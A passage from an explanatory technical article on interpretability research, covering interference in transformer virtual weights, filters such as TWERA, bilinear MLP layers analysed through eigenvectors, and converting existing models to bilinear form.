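This conflicts with Anthropic's comparison, in which transcoders clearly beat neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic kept only the neurons with the highest activations, whereas their own method chooses neurons by their estimated effect on the output. However, they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than with cross-layer transcoders on the same model. The evidence that transcoders give smaller circuits is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, although transcoder features may still be easier to interpret.

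Neuron graphs share some limits with the other graphs. RelP does not explain where the model attends, and the graphs still need a lot of interpretation. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They consider even the lists of neurons too long for a person to interpret easily, and have since built a system that automates the tracing and describes groups of neurons in words.

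## Why can circuits not simply be read off an ordinary transformer's weights?

Unlike an attribution graph, an explanation based on a model's weights could cover every prompt. One obstacle is the MLPs' nonlinear functions. Another is that many connections, even among those that cross no nonlinear function, are by-products of fitting a large number of features into a narrow residual stream.

### How unrelated features come to look connected

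If one layer writes to the residual stream with the matrix $W_O^{1}$ and a later layer reads from it with $W_I^{2}$, the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues defined are the entries of the product

$$V = W_I^{2}\, W_O^{1}$$

Each entry of $V$ belongs to one pair of units. If the source unit $s$ writes in the direction $d_s$ and the target unit $t$ reads in the direction $e_t$, then

$$V_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

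A source with activation $a_s$ adds $a_s V_{s \to t}$ to the target's input.

These directions have to share relatively few dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many neurons will read from it in later layers.

A small example shows what this does to the virtual weights. Take three features in two dimensions, 120° apart, and let a later layer read each feature along its own direction:

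$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the features represent French text, a plural subject and a date, and the model only needs to pass each one on unchanged. The ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Someone reading the real table would conclude that the French text feature inhibits the other two.

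The model can tolerate these false connections if the features are rarely active together. When only the French feature is active, the later layer reads 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the errors. When the French and plural features are both active, the layer reads 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it reads each active feature at half strength. False connections can also be positive. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues found toy networks that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring features have an inner product of 0.31, so each one appears to activate its two neighbours.

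Some overlaps are meaningful. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle for "rock", "paper" and "scissors", which a model might place in one plane because they are related. The inner products are also −0.5 in this case, so they are not enough to tell whether an overlap reflects a relationship or a lack of space.

Connections between features also interfere with one another, which Olah called "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2023. The interference between two connections is the overlap of their sources multiplied by the overlap of their targets. If a model has a connection of strength 1 from "Paris" to "say France", and another pair of features overlaps with these two by 0.3 at each end, that pair gets a connection of strength $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ as a by-product. One such by-product is small, but they add up because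 a large model fits many connections into the same few thousand dimensions.

### Weighting connections by what is active together

Anthropic's interpretability team ran into this problem in 2025 when it tried to read virtual weights between transcoder features in an 18-layer research model. Many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear link to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many connected features were never active together, including a significant proportion of the pairs with the largest one in a million positive weights.

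The team's remedy was to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. Its main measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting most heavily the tokens on which the target is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero however large the virtual weight. Ranking by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections understandable.

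However, the fraction can dominate the score. A virtual weight of 0.01 between features that are often active together might be multiplied by 5, giving 0.05, while a weight of 2 between features that are rarely active together might be multiplied by 0.001, giving 0.002. The ranking then depends more on which features occur together than on which affect each other. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so an important connection scores zero.

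Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that TWERA also depends on the choice of text. Their alternative, WeightLens, picks out virtual weights that are far larger than the others, typically more than three or four standard deviations from the mean. It uses these to list tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model on each token and keeps those that do. For features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. But many features depend on context, and WeightLens cannot describe those from weights alone. It also cannot check the tokens that a feature appears to promote in the output.

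TWERA has since been somewhat useful for telling similar features apart. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent "green". TWERA linked the first mainly to features for web colour codes and the second to features for naming colours. Only suppressing the second feature changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass.

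The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one particular feature changed the model's output. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only text that activated the features. Adding their TWERA connections improved the score to 0.381. The gain is modest and the test was small, but listing the output tokens that each feature directly promotes helped much less (0.446).

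Restricting the analysis to one subject worked better. Anthropic's team took the 2,931 features that were prominent on sums of two numbers below 100 and looked only at the virtual weights between them. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for a sum ending in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8. This method gives a general account of part of the model's arithmetic, but researchers have to choose a subject narrow enough for most of the interference to disappear.

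Olah and colleagues avoided the interference problem by using attribution graphs, which narrow the analysis further, to a single prompt. Inactive features contribute nothing, and so few features are active on any one token that nearly all the virtual weights can be ignored without any filter. Any interference between the remaining features did affect the model on that prompt, so it belongs in the explanation.

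### A toy model with known connections

To judge a filter for interference, researchers need to know which connections are real. In 2025, Olah and colleagues trained networks to imitate a known layer while representing its features in fewer dimensions than there were features. The simplest network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them, so the only real connections were from each feature to itself. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

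In that network, one could almost separate the real weights from the interference weights by size. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had suggested that they are harder to separate in real models, so Olah and colleagues built a second toy network, with 128 features and 16 dimensions, to imitate a layer with random, sparse connections. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

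Interference can be defined in two ways. One is as the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, which nobody knows for a real model. The other counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a transcoder with 30 million features has about 900 trillion pairs of features.

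Olah and colleagues therefore used the second definition to test scores that take less compute, including the size of the weight, TWERA and how often the weight has any effect. These scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they preserved than by how many of the real weights they found. The researchers present all this as preliminary.

Olah and colleagues also ask whether it is safe to ignore interference weights once they have been found. These weights are part of the model and may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment work can mostly ignore them, but say that this needs serious scrutiny.

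### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, moved from toy networks to a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window is 1,024 tokens. The researchers left out normalisation so that they could multiply the matrices exactly.

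A one-layer model is easier to analyze because its inputs and outputs are tokens, whose identities are known. Only the MLP needed a transcoder, which had 4,096 features. Turner and colleagues then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The counts below depend on the sizes of these sets.

| Source | Target | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit, directly | 21.0 million |
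| Token or position | Feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position | Logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score in one of four heads | 104.9 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

With the transcoder's errors added back, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. It has over 100 times as many weights because each pair of features has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

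In one of the researchers' examples, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Of the three main paths to the output, the direct path ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

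Turner and colleagues use two measures to show that this weight is interference. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. This approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. A large weight can score very low if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Suppose that a token makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of text. A weight of 3 from it to a target with a probability of 0.00001 scores about 0.00000005, while a weight of 2 to a target with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.00042, over 9,000 times as much.

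A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes it. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss on a given token by

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if the target is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the weight from "IN" to "utions", $w$ is positive and the target is never correct, so only the first term applies, and it is negative. Removing the weight therefore improves the prediction every time "IN" appears. The weight does little damage, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

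The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that represents Chinese text, they lead to pieces of Chinese characters. But for one that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic script down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

A third feature is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position information that arrives through attention almost exactly offsets them. Attention to nearby code activates the feature instead. Other whitespace tokens receive similar input through attention, but strong negative direct weights mostly prevent them from activating the feature. The effectiveness ranking revealed these negative weights because it compares a feature's activation with and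 without each weight. A score based on features being active together would tend to miss them.

### Why a better filter may not be enough

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), which means that the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1% on a typical prediction. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. For comparison, the whole model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing weights in order of size instead raised the loss much more.

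Most of the virtual weights are nearly useless, but the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original parameter count, badly damaged the predictions.

A filter based on helpfulness might do better, but applying it to every weight would take too much computation even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues instead measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. They needed that much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. About 48% of the sampled weights helped on average, and tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit. A filter that kept exactly the helpful weights would therefore still leave tens of millions to interpret.

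The researchers conclude that the problem lies mainly in the choice of basis, the set of units they measure connections between. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose that 1,000 tokens end words, 1,000 begin them, and the model has learned that any of the first group can precede any of the second. Connecting individual tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove them. With one unit for "ends a word" and one for "begins a word", the same computation takes 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second.

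This argument is plausible, but Turner and colleagues have not found such a basis, and one of their estimates suggests that more weights might be filtered out. Most helpful weights help very little, so 2.4% of the weights in the sample accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, though reaching 99% took 13.6%. Keeping 2.4% of all the virtual weights would leave about 8 million, less than three times the original number of parameters. It is unknown whether the model would still work, because the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

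Some of the density may also come from imperfect units, since several transcoder features each respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. This cannot explain the interference between "IN" and "utions", which involves only tokens and the direct path, but it could inflate the number of helpful weights elsewhere. A better transcoder might reduce that number.

The one-layer model lacks much of what makes larger transformers hard to read. It has no connections from features in one layer to features in the next, and no heads that use the output of earlier heads, as induction heads do. In a deep model, both ends of most virtual weights would be learned features whose meaning is uncertain. The model was also still improving when training stopped, and Olah and colleagues had found that interference looks more structured in toy networks that have finished training. The new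 measures also don't scale well, except those for weights that lead straight to the logits, so researchers working on large models still depend on approximations such as TWERA.

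## How does a bilinear layer make weights readable?

Turner and colleagues had to use a transcoder for the connections that pass through their model's MLP. Researchers can instead build the model with a bilinear layer, an MLP that needs no such substitute. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other nonlinearity, so researchers can calculate from its weights exactly how any two inputs combine. This removes the MLP's nonlinear activation function as an obstacle to reading circuits from weights, but interference between overlapping features remains.

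### Why a ReLU neuron's weights have no fixed meaning

The simplest nonlinear function in common use is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

If $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. If $x_2 = 5$, the same change leaves the output at 0. The weight on $x_1$ is 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the weight alone whether changing $x_1$ will change the output. A neuron in a real MLP has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a change in any of them can cancel the effect of the others.

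Studying the inputs two at a time doesn't solve this. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and each input is either 0 or 1. The output is 0 when one or two inputs are on and 1 when all three are. Someone who tested every pair would conclude that the neuron never responds.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains the difficulty by rewriting a ReLU layer as

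$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = m(x) \odot Wx$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $m(x)$ contains a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The part $Wx$ is easy to analyse. But the only general way to find $m(x)$ is to run the layer on $x$ and see which neurons come on, so the equation explains nothing. A layer with 20 neurons can have over a million on-off patterns, and, as *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) notes, such a layer applies a separate linear function in each of the regions into which it divides the possible inputs. Researchers can make the layer linear by fixing the pattern that occurs on one prompt, but the explanation then covers only inputs with the same pattern.

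### Replacing the ReLU with a multiplication

A bilinear layer computes

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

and a third matrix, $P$, turns the result into an update to the residual stream. Many language models already use something close to this, the gated linear unit, which applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors before multiplying. A bilinear layer leaves that function out.

If $w$ and $v$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to one unit, the unit's output is

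$$(w^\top x)(v^\top x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

This is a sum over pairs of inputs. The effect of $x_3$ still depends on the other inputs, but only through products such as $x_3 x_7$, whose weights are the same for every input. Sharkey's note calls a ReLU layer "fully nonlinear" because its output is not a sum of such products.

The table $w v^\top$, with one entry for each pair of inputs, is the unit's interaction matrix. Stacking the tables for all the units gives a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. For a 512-dimensional residual stream, the full tensor, with $P$ included, would have 134 million entries. But $W$, $V$ and $P$ determine all of them, so researchers can compute just the slice they need.

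That slice is usually the one for a particular output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Paris". It is a weighted sum of the units' tables:

$$Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top, \qquad c = P^\top u$$

The layer's output along $u$ is then exactly $x^\top Q x$.

One can always make $Q$ symmetric without changing the output. Since $x_1 x_2 = x_2 x_1$, the entries $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ affect the output only through their sum, so each can be replaced with their average. Doing this for every such pair replaces $Q$ with $\tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$. This removes an antisymmetric matrix $A$, meaning that $A^\top = -A$, and $x^\top A x$ is always zero because it equals its own negative.

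The same algebra works for features. If the input is a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with activations $z_i$, the output is

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \left(f_i^\top Q f_j\right)$$

so every pair of features has its own fixed interaction strength. A ReLU does not allow this change of units, because it acts on each neuron separately.

There are a lot of pairs, however. With 2,048 input features, each output has about 2.1 million. A symmetric matrix offers a way to shorten the list, because it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues, then

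$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i \left(e_i^\top x\right)^2$$

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors do not interact, so there are no pairs left to consider. With a 512-dimensional input there are at most 512 terms, and if most eigenvalues are small, a few terms give a good approximation.

### The simplest case: multiplying two inputs

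Suppose that a layer has a single unit, which computes $y = x_1 x_2$. Its weights are $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The table $w v^\top$ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the symmetric version is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $Q$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so $(1, 1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so $(1, -1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.5. Scaling both to length 1 means dividing by $\sqrt2$, and the formula becomes

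$$y = 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, this gives $(25 - 1)/4 = 6$, as it should.

The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the inputs. If $x_1$ meant "the current word is *not*" and $x_2$ meant "the text suggests a word like *bad*", the natural description would be that the unit responds when both are present. The eigenvector description is equally exact but harder to understand. One also has to read the two terms together, because for $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$ the first term alone gives 2.25, although the correct output is zero.

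### From a proposal to a method

Sharkey's 2023 note contained this algebra but no experiments. It extended path expansion, which had not previously covered MLPs, to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. Sharkey also speculated that researchers might learn how a layer builds complicated features from simpler ones, instead of listing every feature. People understand programs similarly, by reading the code without examining every possible run.

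Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced the eigenvector method in *Weight-based Decomposition* and tried it on small models. Pearce, Dooms, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger study, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Reading image classifiers

The clearest results in the 2025 study come from classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network turned an image's 784 pixels into 512 numbers, passed them through one bilinear layer and produced ten scores, one for each digit, so the researchers knew which output directions to study. They computed $Q$ for each digit, found its eigenvectors and converted these back into pixels to view them as pictures.

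For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors, which lower the score, are harder to interpret but generally correspond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right.

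Because the formula squares each match, an eigenvector responds to ink in either its positive or its negative regions, but the two cancel if both contain ink. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, this produced edge detectors. The squared difference between two neighbouring areas is large when only one is bright, as at the gap between trouser legs.

Eigenvectors can also cancel each other. In the 2024 paper, the images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have and 1s do not, so it probably cancels the mistake. In the 2025 study, a badly drawn 5 received about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

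The eigenvectors seem to be similar across training runs. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained networks of the same size from different starting points, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. They also found that a 300-dimensional network lost less than 1% accuracy when they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit.

Another experiment used a puzzle with a known answer. The researcher Stephen Casper had trained an ordinary network to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or the inverted version of that image, and challenged others to discover the rule. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels, and its weights gave one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the next largest had a magnitude of only 0.04. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue closely resembled the hidden image.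 The result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because squaring a match gives the same value for an image and its negative. Pearce and colleagues also had to replace the original network, which the method cannot analyse.

### Overfitting and adversarial masks

Pearce and colleagues could also see signs of overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training examples that don't help with new ones. When they trained a network without any measures against overfitting, its top eigenvectors emphasised stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Accuracy on new images rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate noise, then fell to 97.2% with the most. Some other common remedies, such as randomly switching off units during training, did not remove the stray pixels.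 So the readable pictures depend partly on how researchers train the network.

The researchers then used the eigenvectors to design adversarial masks, faint patterns that make the network misread an image as a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector itself to the image is a crude method, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and the pattern may activate several of them. They instead calculated a mask $m_i$ that matches one eigenvector in a chosen set and none of the others:

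$$e_j^\top m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Making the masks took no training and no runs of the network. Masks for the digit 3 did not look like a 3, but they lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled and made the network classify more images as 3s, even though it had been trained with noise.

For a network trained without noise, the researchers made a mask that changed only pixels at the outer edge, which contain ink in fewer than 1% of images, and it also caused errors. In these experiments, the researchers predicted a failure from the weights and then produced it, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers. Most explanations of circuits in language models have not passed a comparable test.

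### Language models

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a one-layer language model with a bilinear MLP on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They read from the model's weights which pairs of tokens together raise the score of a third token. For one attention head, they listed the 100 strongest pairs that predict a quotation mark. In 99 of them, a verb such as "say" or "whisper" came first, followed by a comma or colon.

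They also studied the eigenvectors for "swim", after subtracting the average direction for nine other verbs to remove what all verbs share. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence, while a negative one responded to water people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The most important positive eigenvector responded to "love to" and also to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

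Pearce and colleagues then studied a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of a middle layer's MLP, because those inputs are not tokens, and used the weights to calculate how the features interact. Their main example is a circuit in layer 4 that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". If the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the circuit makes "good" more likely.

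The output feature that raises words like "good" gets most of its activation from pairs of input features in which one represents a negation and the other favours words like "bad". Neither has much effect alone, because its interaction with itself is close to zero. This is nearly the same computation as $x_1 x_2$, and the eigenvalues show the same pattern, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). The two corresponding terms cancel when only the sentiment feature is present, and the positive term dominates when a negation is present too.

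Using only these two eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues could predict the output feature's activation moderately well, with a correlation of 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over those on which the feature was active. They say that they cherry-picked this circuit, and they did not report disabling it to see whether the model stopped handling negation. The circuit is a good demonstration that a bilinear layer can contain a readable mechanism, but it is weak evidence about how often bilinear layers do.

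Their broader test covered many output features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. This is encouraging because a feature could have needed hundreds of eigenvectors.

However, the result depended strongly on the autoencoder. In the 335-million-parameter model, the researchers trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last. Reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. An autoencoder that seems good enough by reconstruction error, the usual measure, may therefore produce features that a few eigenvectors cannot explain.

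### What still depends on data

The eigenvector method starts from an output direction. In a shallow network, digits and tokens supply these directions. In a deeper one, researchers have to find meaningful directions inside the model, which Pearce and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. The weights then give the exact interactions between the features, but the choice of features still depends on data. The analysis will miss any feature that the autoencoder missed, such as one that matters only on unusual prompts.

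Higher-order singular value decomposition avoids this by finding the most important output directions from the tensor itself. On MNIST, the top direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal line, such as 5. Some of the less important directions were hard to describe, and the researchers did not find the results more interpretable than those for individual digits. They did not test the method on a language model.

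Another option is to work backwards, treating each eigenvector in one layer as an output direction for the previous layer. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer image classifier. But each eigenvector produces a full set of eigenvectors in the previous layer, so with 300 dimensions, two layers produce 90,000 eigenvectors per output and three produce 27 million.

Eigenvectors also represent features poorly when there are more features than dimensions. The eigenvectors of one matrix are perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. Three features that share a plane cannot each have their own eigenvector, because a plane can hold at most two mutually perpendicular directions. An eigenvector may therefore combine several meanings, or the same meaning may be spread across several eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this to be more of a problem in language, where each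 input contains only a few of the many possible features.

Interference also affects the interaction strengths. If a unit multiplies the directions of "not" and "bad", an unrelated feature that overlaps with both will interact weakly with itself. The weights give the exact strength of this interaction, but the interaction may be as useless to the model as the false connections in an ordinary transformer.

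Pearce and colleagues' experiments support the claim that researchers can read the weights of individual MLPs in fairly small models if they already have good features. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that reading weights is viable "even for large language models".

### What a bilinear layer costs in performance

An easily analysed model is of limited use if it predicts much worse than other models. The first evidence on how well bilinear layers predict came from research unrelated to interpretability. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several kinds of MLP, with equal numbers of parameters and operations, in a transformer that fills in missing text. The bilinear version had a lower loss than an ordinary ReLU MLP, 1.648 against 1.677. It did slightly worse than SwiGLU, a gated unit with a smooth nonlinear function that is now common in open language models.

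Later experiments also found small differences. Pearce and colleagues compared the layers in six-layer models trained on TinyStories. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) used a four-layer model and the same kind of text. The table gives the final losses, which are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Gated ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
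|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 1.645 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, same amount of data | 1.332 | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen | 1.902 | 1.907 | 1.904 |

In Pearce and colleagues' experiment, a SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. With equal training time the gap almost disappeared, because each step of the bilinear model was faster. They warn that better software for the other layers could reduce this speed advantage. A bilinear model would then take slightly longer to train to the same loss, even where data is plentiful.

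These are all small models. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Logan Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed "basically the same". Replacing the attention layers as well reduced performance somewhat. The MLP result suggests that the penalty for a bilinear MLP does not grow quickly with model size, but leading models are far larger than 500 million parameters.

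The gap can be larger on other tasks. On MNIST, Abohwo and Mosen measured a final loss of 0.143 for a bilinear network and 0.073 for SwiGLU, although both classified 97.8% of the images correctly. As a compromise, they propose a gate that is roughly quadratic over a middle range of inputs and closer to linear elsewhere. A network with this gate had a loss of 0.083, and its most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But the output of such a layer is not exactly $x^\top Q x$, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately.

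### Converting models that already exist

Most existing models do not have bilinear layers, and training a large one from the start is expensive. Pearce and colleagues tried converting a trained model instead. SwiGLU uses the function

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}$$

with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function is simply $x/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. One can therefore remove the nonlinearity gradually by lowering $\beta$ while training continues.

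They did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept its original activation function. On a typical prediction, the converted model gave the correct token about 5% less probability. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The conversion used one GPU and a tiny fraction of the original amount of training data.

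The conversion takes little enough compute to be worth trying on larger models. But neither paper reports any circuits from the converted TinyLlama, and nobody has shown that the conversion preserves the original model's mechanisms. Training might replace some of them with others that give similar outputs, and an explanation of the converted model would then not accurately describe how the original works.

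Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculate the quadratic function that best approximates a trained network, without changing the network itself. Their formulas assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, so the method needs only the data's means and covariances. The resulting function has the same form as a bilinear layer, so researchers can study its eigenvectors in the same way.

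Belrose and Rigg tested the quadratic approximation on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. It explained over 95% of the variation in the network's outputs on artificial data that imitates MNIST. The exact calculation for mixtures required too much computation, so they adjusted the quadratic approximation by training it on samples. They also made a linear approximation and removed its four most important directions from the images, which lowered the original network's accuracy to below 50%. The linear approximation had therefore captured information that the network uses.

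A single ReLU shows why the quadratic approximation works so well, and where it fails. If the input $z$ follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best quadratic approximation is about

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z^2$$

The approximation explains 97% of the variation. At $z = 2$ it correctly gives 2.0, and at $z = -1$ it gives −0.1 instead of 0. But at $z = -4$, far outside the usual range, it gives 1.4 even though the neuron is off. An explanation based on the approximation would therefore be least reliable on unusual inputs, whereas the formula for a real bilinear layer is exact on every input.

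## Which open problems do compositional networks make tractable?

Researchers can interpret a single bilinear layer from its weights, but a language model may have dozens of layers, and working backwards through them one eigenvector at a time soon produces millions of eigenvectors. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the whole stack at once, using compositional networks, which contain only layers that researchers can write exactly as tensors and therefore combine algebraically.

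In an online tutorial, their CompInterp project makes four main claims for these networks:

- Researchers can learn what a model does from its weights, without a dataset that might miss some of its behaviour.
- They can calculate exactly how any feature affects the rest of the network.
- They can rank directions inside the model by their importance to the whole network.
- They can describe exactly how features interact.

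The algebra behind these claims is sound for a single layer and mostly sound for deeper networks. But researchers have tried it mainly on small image classifiers and very small language models, and few people work on it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability.

### Tensor networks

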